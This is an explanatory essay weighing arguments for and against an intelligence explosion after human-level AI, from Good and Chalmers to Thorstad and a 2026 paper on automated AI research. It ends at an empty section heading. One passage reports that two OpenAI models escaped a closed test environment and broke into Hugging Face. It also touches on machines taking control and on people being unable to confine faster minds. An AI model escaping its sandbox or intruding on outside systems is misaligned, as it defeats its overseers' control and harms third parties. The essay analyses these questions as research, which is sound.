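# Whether human-level machine intelligence would set off a technological singularity

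## What the singularity claim says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI systems that build better AI systems drive progress so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens next. The argument is that designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine that could do all human intellectual work could also design AI, and the systems it produced might be better designers than it was. Some researchers expect this to lead to runaway progress. Others expect AI research to speed up considerably without running away, and a third group sees no reason to expect explosive progress.

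### Good's argument

In his BBC radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) added the mechanism that is still central to the debate. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

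Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. His guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up much better, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

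Good began with a machine already far above every human being. Most of the argument now starts lower down, with human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as capable people. The lower start makes the conclusion harder to reach. People of human ability built the first such machine, so the machine ought to be able to do the same work. But the same work at the same pace yields only the progress that people were making anyway. For an explosion, three things have to be true:

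1. Human-level machines could improve on their own design.
2. Each improvement would make the next one come faster, or make it larger.
3. The process would continue until machines stood far above human ability.

The philosopher David Chalmers later turned this reasoning into a formal argument with explicit premises in *The Singularity*, but the rough version is enough to show that the argument fails if any of its three assumptions is false.

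Machines might match people at most things and still be unable to improve their own design. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did more than anyone to popularise the idea of the singularity, described in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) how it might never happen. In that scenario, computer hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody manages to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world has some very powerful machines but cannot improve them further. Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

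Machines might also improve themselves without any acceleration. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, since each improvement would have to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.8, the first improvement leads to 0.8 more, then 0.64, then 0.51, and the total never exceeds five. If it is 1.2, the twentieth round alone brings about 38. Even then, progress slows down if each round takes twice as long as the last.

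Finally, acceleration might start and then stop. Physical limits, a shortage of chips, or a lack of problems on which extra intelligence makes much difference could end it. If machines stopped improving when they were a little better than the best human researchers, progress would be quick for a while and then slow down, leaving people with a large supply of very good artificial colleagues. That would be an enormous change, but it would not leave human intelligence far behind.

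### Three meanings of "singularity"

People who argue about the singularity are often arguing about different things. The word is older than Good's paper. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about technological progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge, who quotes the remark, notes that von Neumann appears to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

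Yudkowsky's essay separates three schools. Good's is the intelligence explosion: a feedback process in which intelligence produces more intelligence.

Vinge describes the singularity as a horizon beyond which we can't predict the future. Once minds greater than human exist, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The usual argument is that nobody can work out what a much more intelligent mind will do without being that intelligent. Yudkowsky's example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did. However, a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict who will win. Vinge's horizon doesn't require machines that design other machines. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, including close links between people and computers and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected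 runaway growth in intelligence to follow, but a single superhuman mind that never improved itself would be enough to make the future unpredictable in his sense.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) uses "singularity" for a period in which technology changes so quickly that it transforms human life for good. He argues from history that technology as a whole advances exponentially and that its rate of progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then see about 20,000 years' worth of progress, measured at the rate of its opening years, and people would merge with their machines along the way. Kurzweil says the growth rates "will still be finite", though so steep that they look vertical to anyone living through them, whereas in mathematics a singularity can mean growth that reaches infinity at a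 finite date.

The three ideas support one another in their moderate forms, but Yudkowsky points out that their strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's exponential curves to 2099 assumes that people can foresee a world full of superhuman minds, which Vinge denies. They also assume that progress will not suddenly speed up when machines take over the research, whereas Good expected that it would. So evidence of rapid technological change supports Kurzweil's idea but gives little support to Good's.

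The current debate mostly combines Good's mechanism with Vinge's consequence. In this usage, an intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, so that years of advances take months or less. The singularity is the point at which such an explosion makes events impossible for humans to predict or control. An explosion could happen without a singularity. For example, five years of progress in one year, followed by a plateau, would count as an explosion, but people might get through it with their institutions intact.

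### What "human-level" means

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), reject the idea that people and machines can be placed on a single scale. The term "human-level" suggests such a scale, with animals near the bottom, people above them and machines moving up. Riemer and Peter observe that AI systems outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code but are hopeless at some things any child can do.

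AI's abilities have become extremely uneven. Jeremy Kahn reports in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. No human mathematician has a record like that. Yet AI companies still relied on people to decide which research to pursue and to check the results.

Riemer and Peter are right that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning when two minds have such different strengths, but the explosion argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. It needs a machine that does each of the jobs that make up AI research (having ideas, writing code, running experiments, judging results, choosing what to try next) about as well as a capable person. By the time a machine met this standard at its weakest job, it would be far better than people at others, so a human-level machine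 would never have a mix of abilities much like a person's. A weakness matters to the argument only if it affects one of these jobs. An AI system that cannot fold laundry could still automate AI research, but if a system wrote superb code and could not tell a promising experiment from a pointless one, people would still limit the pace of research.

An intelligence explosion is supposed to end in superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

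### How AI systems get better

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. To train it, developers pass huge amounts of text and other data through the network while a program gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. After training, users can send the model questions or tasks. Many copies can run at once, and the weights don't change as they run.

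Riemer and Peter rest much of their case on this division. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter write that the models were identical afterwards, having learned nothing from the break-in. They argue that today's AI cannot make itself smarter, because a smarter model requires another training run.

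This describes the systems correctly but fails as an objection to Good, because his machine designs a better machine and doesn't need to rewrite itself while running. Recursive self-improvement, the usual name for the process, covers any case in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then help build better ones again, with or without people taking part. Fixed weights do delay the process, because each new generation needs its own training run, which takes time and money. Riemer and Peter make a stronger point when they add that people still start each of these training and engineering cycles.

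Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. AI systems can become more capable through hardware progress, which provides more compute through better chips or more of them. They can also improve through software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods that get more out of the same compute.

Software and hardware improve at very different speeds. A better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as someone trains a model with it, while a new chip factory takes years to build. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback processes: AI improving software, AI improving chip technology, and AI expanding chip production. Forethought expects AI to automate the software work first and chip production last, with the shortest delays in software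 and the longest in chip production. Software alone might produce an explosion while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. If it couldn't sustain one, software and better chip designs together might, or all three processes might be needed. A good argument against a software-driven explosion therefore doesn't rule out the slower kinds.

### The dispute in 2026

By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), that the company's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. Whether this amounts to recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that some companies count any contribution by AI to the next model,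 while others count only AI that builds the next model on its own. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, which meets the looser definition. The stricter definition had not been met. In August, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, people still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

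Heads of AI companies began to announce that the singularity had arrived. Elon Musk had been saying so since January. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills", and Clark told bankers and economists at the IMF that it was here. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered it on January 1st, though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". In November, John Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

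Riemer and Peter answered Altman within days. They read Vinge as saying that a singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and exceeds human intelligence, and they find neither trait in the systems Altman sells. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, Fanie van Rooyen (2026) consulted two South African experts who agreed with each other on the test but reached opposite conclusions.

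Part of this disagreement is about what "singularity" means. Clark means that AI has begun to speed up science as a whole to a pace people will struggle to follow, and he can cite solutions to famous mathematical problems in support. The Collisons had business figures, and Kahn reports that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year and that the number of companies forming through its incorporation service more than doubled. These signs of rapid change fit Kurzweil's sense of the word, but they do not establish that each advance in AI brings the next one sooner, as Good's explosion requires. Whether that happens is a question of fact, and the evidence has to come from inside AI research, where the companies have only recently begun to publish measurements.

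The answer affects how long people would have to adapt, whether they could control the machines, and how power would be distributed. Axios notes that even a rapid explosion in the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, since companies have to redesign their work and governments have to build expertise. But if AI advanced by years in a matter of months, rules written for one generation of systems would apply to machines several generations later. Good made his account conditional on the machine being docile, and Vinge doubted that people could confine a mind much faster than their own. The writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, questions whether the safety debate should centre on the explosion, and an AI system can indeed do serious harm without improving itself. Speed would still affect how many chances people had to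 notice and correct a mistake. A company or country six months behind the leader can catch up at an ordinary pace, but in an explosion those six months could amount to years of progress. The fear of falling that far behind gives every competitor a reason not to slow down.

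## The case that human-level machines would set off an intelligence explosion

Good asserted in one sentence that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, and he thought this step was beyond question. Most people who share his conclusion now accept that the step needs an argument. Chalmers gave a formal one in 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 then asked what would make each improvement lead to the next one faster. The latest version of the argument, from September 2026, concerns the kind of AI system that companies already use in their own research.

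### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers measures machines against people. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
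3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, before too long. He qualifies each line of the argument with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. A superintelligence that arrived forty years after the first human-level machine would therefore fit his argument, though few people would now call that an explosion. He thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the final step, because AI+ systems, which are more intelligent than humans, would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

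He gives two main reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. Anyone who asks what human-level machines would lead to has already granted this premise, so only the other two still need support.

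The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Human reproduction doesn't obviously qualify, since getting better at it would not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer doesn't qualify either, at least on its own, because a more accurate copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning does seem to qualify, because if a learning algorithm produced a human-level system, a better algorithm or more training should produce a better system. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which helps Chalmers's case. An opponent would have to hold that intelligence stops, or becomes very hard to increase, at almost exactly the human level, and there is no obvious reason why it should. People could go beyond human level without the machine's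 help, and would probably have to if it were no smarter than an average human, since the average human can't design AI systems.

The third premise describes the explosion. Chalmers argues that the first AI+ to be more intelligent than its creator can build a machine more intelligent than any that creator could have built. The new machine is also more intelligent than its own creator, so it can do the same, and so can its successor. If each step increases intelligence by at least some fixed ratio, enough steps will produce superintelligence.

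The steps keep their size only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, as in an example Chalmers gives (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting point. The sequence then never reaches superintelligence, even though every machine designs a successor better than itself.

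The thesis needs to hold only within some type of machine, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. As evidence, Chalmers compares Turing with an average human. He suggests that the gap in design ability between them was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing of importance. So a 10% gain in ability might well produce a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. This is only one suggestive example, and Chalmers claims only "some plausibility" for the thesis. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity.

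Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with any ability that helps a system create systems with more of that ability. His example is programming, because machines that program well might create machines that program better. Other abilities would grow along with this one only if they were correlated with it, which Chalmers finds more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy. This version suits AI research, since much of it is programming, but it leaves open how far an explosion in that field would extend to other abilities.

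In the phrase "absent defeaters", a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, as would a decision not to build the next generation. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters like the latter were the most likely. He keeps the category narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence. Diminishing returns therefore don't count as a defeater. If they set in early enough, the machines lack the ability to design much better successors, and the third premise is false. Chalmers allows that a shortage of resources could be classified either way.

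### Yudkowsky on reinvesting intelligence

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the proportionality thesis as a problem about investment. Researchers put cognitive work into building better minds, and those minds supply more cognitive work, which can be reinvested in building even better ones. The outcome depends on the return from each round of reinvestment.

He describes three possibilities. In the "intelligence fizzle", each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more effort. Engineers could build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but millions of such machines would accomplish only a little more than one and would not be worth the cost. In the "intelligence combustion", returns are about as good as human civilisation has had so far, and AI gradually raises the economy's growth rate as it takes over more of the work. The third, the explosion, requires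 much higher returns and a short wait between rounds of investment.

Yudkowsky illustrates how much the wait matters with the first man-made nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerged after a delay. If each neutron had produced an average of 1.0006 undelayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the reactor is not evidence about AI. In the analogy, an AI system that had to wait for new chip factories would be like Fermi's reactor. He expects one that could rewrite its own software, or rent more computers, to be like a reactor that didn't depend on delayed neutrons.

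Yudkowsky cites the evolution of the human brain as evidence that the returns are high. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve as it rose, natural selection should have needed far longer for each further gain. The fossil record doesn't show this slowdown. On his rough dates, the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. A graph of brain size against time is either straight or curves moderately upward.

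Returns could still have fallen despite steady progress if selection for intelligence grew stronger over time. Yudkowsky thinks it probably did, since hominids competed more and more with their brains, but he argues from population genetics that returns can't have fallen very far. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a whole population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N* individuals. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, that means a 6% chance and 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, it means a 0.6% chance and 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen close to zero, the brain would almost have stopped evolving. Yudkowsky adds that, with sharply falling returns, other species should have had time to nearly catch up with us, and none did.

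Natural selection improved the brain from outside, and a smarter *Homo erectus* did not make natural selection work any better. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if a mind did the work of improving itself, which he calls "folding in" the curve. Progress that was steady under a constant outside influence should then accelerate, because each gain makes the mind better at improving itself. People developed agriculture, science and computers, but they have never been able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving machine will usually either get stuck, because it is too weak to make useful improvements without help, or break through into rapid growth.

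The fossil record stops at human beings, so it contains no direct evidence about how hard it is to go further. Yudkowsky answers that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just past the human level. The human mind also leaves obvious room for improvement, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He admits that the steps that were hard for evolution may not be the ones that are hard for engineers, who might beat evolution easily up to *Homo erectus* and only narrowly after that. The evolutionary argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that progress would stall at the human level, but it doesn't establish how high the returns would be above it.

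### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom says that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes optimisation power as the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance, he explains, is the amount of this effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence.

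Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise in two stages. First, a machine that reaches human level will attract attention and money, so more people will work on improving it. Later, the machine will reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which its improvement comes mainly from its own work. From then on, each gain in its intelligence also increases the effort going into the next improvement.

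*Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, illustrates the crossover with a company that is far from reaching it. Suppose that Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and that its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, and Google makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast. This is a feedback loop, but it has almost no effect. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and so on, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the employees nearly 10% more productive, which would be enough for the loop to start to matter.

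Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a paper that rejects Bostrom's conclusion, turns the ratio into an equation. With simpler letters than his, it reads:

d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / *R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *R* is its recalcitrance, *b* is the effort people put in, and *aI* is the system's own effort, which grows with its intelligence. The crossover comes when *aI* exceeds *b*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. Thorstad reports that Bostrom acknowledges this growth might be quite modest.

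The percentage growth rate can keep rising only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence increases. Bostrom looks for evidence of such a fall in the history of computing. Suppose constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which he considers roughly in line with past progress in chips and software. The second doubling adds twice as much capacity as the first for the same effort, so recalcitrance must have halved.

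Now suppose that the machine contributes as much effort as people do at the crossover, and that its contribution then grows in proportion to its capacity. If recalcitrance keeps falling as before, the next doubling takes about seven and a half months instead of 18, the one after that less than five, and the third less than three. Mathematically, capacity becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. Physical limits would prevent that, but the example shows why Bostrom expects progress to speed up so much once the system supplies its own optimisation power. It also shows how much his argument depends on the assumption that human effort was constant. Thorstad disputes that assumption because the research effort behind better chips grew greatly over the period.

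Bostrom had other reasons to expect that a machine near human level would be easy to improve. Someone might discover the one insight that an otherwise finished system lacked. A machine that had learned to read might quickly absorb the whole internet. Its owners might buy it far more hardware. The last two reasons are weaker now. A comment on *Superintelligence 6* predicted that developers would use up such easy gains on the way to human-level AI, and training today's models has already used up many of them.

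Bostrom concluded that going from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he didn't rule out decades or longer. Because some of the easy gains are gone, his case depends more on optimisation power, and therefore on whether machines reach the crossover. The reading-group guide describes the approach to the crossover as the most controversial part of his argument.

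### An automated research workforce

The September 2026 version of the argument starts with many machines instead of a single one that improves itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could soon do most or all of AI research. The paper's 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They say preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible, a weaker claim than Good's "unquestionably".

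The paper proposes that as AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective workforce, meaning total research labour measured in human researchers. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper concentrates on software, where the delays are shortest.

Human-level machines could speed up progress even if none were cleverer than a good human researcher, because a company that has one can run as many copies as its chips allow.

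Chan and colleagues estimate the number of copies by dividing the amount of text that a company's models can produce in a day by the amount that one researcher's daily work would take. They count in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model generates one at a time. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, or ten trillion. For the other figure, the authors use a test in which AI systems worked on AI research problems for up to eight hours, about one working day. The systems produced 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average, or half a million. Then:

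10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That makes 20 million. A day's work might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. They might well cost more, for example if they are larger or reason for longer. If they cost a hundred times as much, the central estimate would fall to 200,000, which is still far more people than any AI company employs in research. The automated workforce would shrink to 2,000, no larger than the human one, only if costs rose a thousandfold and the bottom of the range were correct. The estimate also counts everything that OpenAI could generate, and a company with paying customers could spare only part of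 that for research. Even so, the estimate could be much too high and a company with expert-level systems would still have far more research labour than it has now.

Chan and colleagues argue that this extra labour could speed up AI progress a lot, because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. This is a reasonable argument that labour matters, though the first extra million researchers could still add much less than the first thousand did.

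The workforce would also keep growing beyond twenty million. The price of a given level of language model performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Some of this comes from cheaper hardware, but a substantial part comes from software. Every fall in running costs lets the same chips run more researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that, under full automation, today's pace of efficiency gains alone would expand the workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

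Software can also improve by making each system more capable, and then the authors have to decide how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. They assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to capability, which they call "potentially questionable". This assumption plays much the same role in their argument as Chalmers's proportionality thesis does in his. They say the truth could be more favourable to an explosion, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. They also think the limited evidence suggests that the growing workforce would outpace the growing difficulty of the research.

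An obvious objection is that technology has helped improve itself before without setting off an explosion. For decades, engineers have used computers to design better chips, which make better computers for designing the next ones.

Chan and colleagues reply that the difference is how much of the work the technology does. Suppose that design software handles 20% of the work on a new chip and becomes ten times faster. The job still takes 82% as long as before, because the engineers are no faster at the other 80%. If AI handled 90% of the work, the same speedup would cut the job to 19% of the original time, and if AI handled all of it, to 10%. As AI replaces people in more of the research, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the next round of research.

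The reply explains why better chips never set off an explosion, and it is consistent with Yudkowsky's point that people had to run every earlier feedback loop with the same brains. It also means the case for an explosion depends on AI taking over nearly all of the research. If people still do a fifth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast machines can't make the research more than five times faster.

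Chan and colleagues concede that at least four frictions work against an explosion:

- Research has diminishing returns. The easy discoveries come first, and additional researchers may duplicate one another's work or struggle to divide it up.
- Researchers need compute to run experiments and data to train models, and a shortage of either could slow software progress.
- Some tasks may prove hard to automate and hold up the rest.
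- Some parts of the process take a long time. A training run can last three months or more, and long runs could limit the pace even if each new model is a bigger improvement than the last.

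## The case that there will be no explosion

Chan and colleagues treat diminishing returns, slow training runs and other frictions as reasons for uncertainty, but the philosopher David Thorstad thinks such obstacles make an explosion improbable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (May 2024), he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, and for long enough, to leave people far behind.

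### How much growth an explosion needs

Thorstad's opponents mostly have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than the average person. Exponential growth can take a long time to reach that level. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Most defenders of the hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date, as in Bostrom's 18-month example.

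Accelerating growth has rarely lasted. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. Thorstad cites newer projections that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that a claim of sustained acceleration starts out very unlikely and needs correspondingly strong evidence, which a past trend can't provide.

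This is a fair demand on anyone who predicts a thousandfold gain. It has less force against predictions of a smaller explosion, such as five years of progress in one year followed by a plateau. It would also be surprising if the automated workforce that Chan and colleagues describe hardly changed the pace of research. Growth can also be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes a neglected class of such growth, which does not reach infinity at a finite date.

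### Obstacles along the way

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and for less than one in the 2000s. Machines would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the problems left to solve, not from who is working on them. Even small increases in difficulty compound, so if each improvement takes 5% more work than the last, the hundredth takes about 125 times as much as the first.

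But the workforce compounds too. If each improvement also adds 10% to the effective workforce, the hundredth improvement takes about a hundredth of the time the first took. If each adds only 3%, the hundredth takes nearly seven times as long as the first. So the growing difficulty of research rules out an explosion only if it outpaces the growth in research labour. Thorstad allows that this difficulty may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and that much progress might be enough for a short explosion.

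Thorstad next points to bottlenecks. He is right that a single one is enough to slow growth, but if only a tenth of the work can't be sped up, research can still go up to ten times as fast, enough to fit five years of progress into six months. If half the work can't be sped up, research can at most double in speed, which rules out an explosion. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the slow part, which Thorstad doesn't estimate. That part may also shrink. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so they could speed up the slow parts as well.

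In 2024, Thorstad also raised the possibility that search algorithms and neural networks were already close to the best achievable performance. The price of a given level of language model performance has kept falling steeply since then, partly because of better software, so there is little sign of that ceiling yet.

Physical limits will certainly stop growth at some point. Chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But these limits rule out an explosion only if they stop growth just above the human level, and Thorstad gives no reason to think that they do.

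His last, more fundamental objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

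Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, asks what would happen if designing machines were like chess in this respect. The rate of improvement would then depend on the logarithm of the machine's intelligence:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* log *I*

A machine that went from 100 to 10,000 on some scale of intelligence would improve only twice as fast as it did at 100. Its intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. If this equation is right, there would not be even a short explosion.

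But the chess evidence depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points to a hundred to one. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The chess results don't establish that better designers bring only slightly faster progress, or the opposite. Thorstad is right that nobody can infer a rise in intelligence from a rise in transistor counts.

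### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average human. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it provides little evidence about whether gains would stay the same size through many generations of machines. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design one. If Chalmers referred to design ability throughout instead, the gap between Turing and the average person would no longer look small, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

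I think this reply would succeed even with a reader who likes Chalmers's conclusion.

It leaves the proportionality thesis with very little support but doesn't show that the thesis is false. Chan and colleagues make a similar assumption about the effective workforce, so part of the problem applies to their work too.

Thorstad also responds to Bostrom's other reasons for expecting an explosion. He finds it plausible that a machine would gain from more reading or more hardware, or that engineers could quickly tidy up a simulated brain, but he thinks these gains are too modest to produce superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, he argues, and has gained only so much from it. Models trained on enormous amounts of text support his view, since they have become far more capable without a sudden leap to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a machine might reach a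 level of general reasoning at which it could rapidly improve itself. Thorstad says that this idea, like that of a single missing insight, only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014. This removes the basis for Bostrom's 18-month calculation, which assumes constant human effort. Growth could still accelerate into an explosion if design effort rose fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of making improvements. For example, a single software advance might make machines both cleverer and cheaper to copy.

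### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, objected to the idea that intelligence is a quantity inside a brain. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that a mind is good at solving the problems posed by its body and surroundings, rather than problems in general. For example, he suggested that a newly made human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days on the sea floor.

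People's abilities also depend on their culture. Children who grow up without human contact don't acquire normal human abilities, and most of what makes an adult capable lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. Chollet observed that none of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed a mind greater than their own, and he saw no reason why one clever machine should do better.

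He also thought that civilisation is a self-improving system, so we already know how such systems behave. Science produces better instruments and methods, which help scientists do more science. Yet by his account, important discoveries arrive at a roughly steady rate, even though the number of scientists and their spending have grown exponentially.

The argument about culture applies well to a lone machine, but less well to millions of machines that learn from human writing and pass their results to one another. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that general intelligence may arrive through societies of AI agents that can do more together than any one model. They expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, as earlier transitions in the history of life were.

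Chollet's point about surroundings holds up better. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) notes that people who expect slow progress often doubt the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a machine that matches top experts at everything. Such a machine might need data from other fields that could take a long time to collect. An explosion could therefore begin in AI research and spread only slowly to medicine or politics. But Chollet wrote when most AI systems did one narrow job. A single model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, so intelligence carries over between subjects more easily than his essay implies.

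The example of science can even support the other side. Suppose steady progress requires research effort to double every twenty years. If machines made effort double every year, the same relationship would imply progress about twenty times as fast. Scientists have never been able to increase their numbers that quickly, so the history of science doesn't show what would happen if they could.

### Being good at a task and being good at improving

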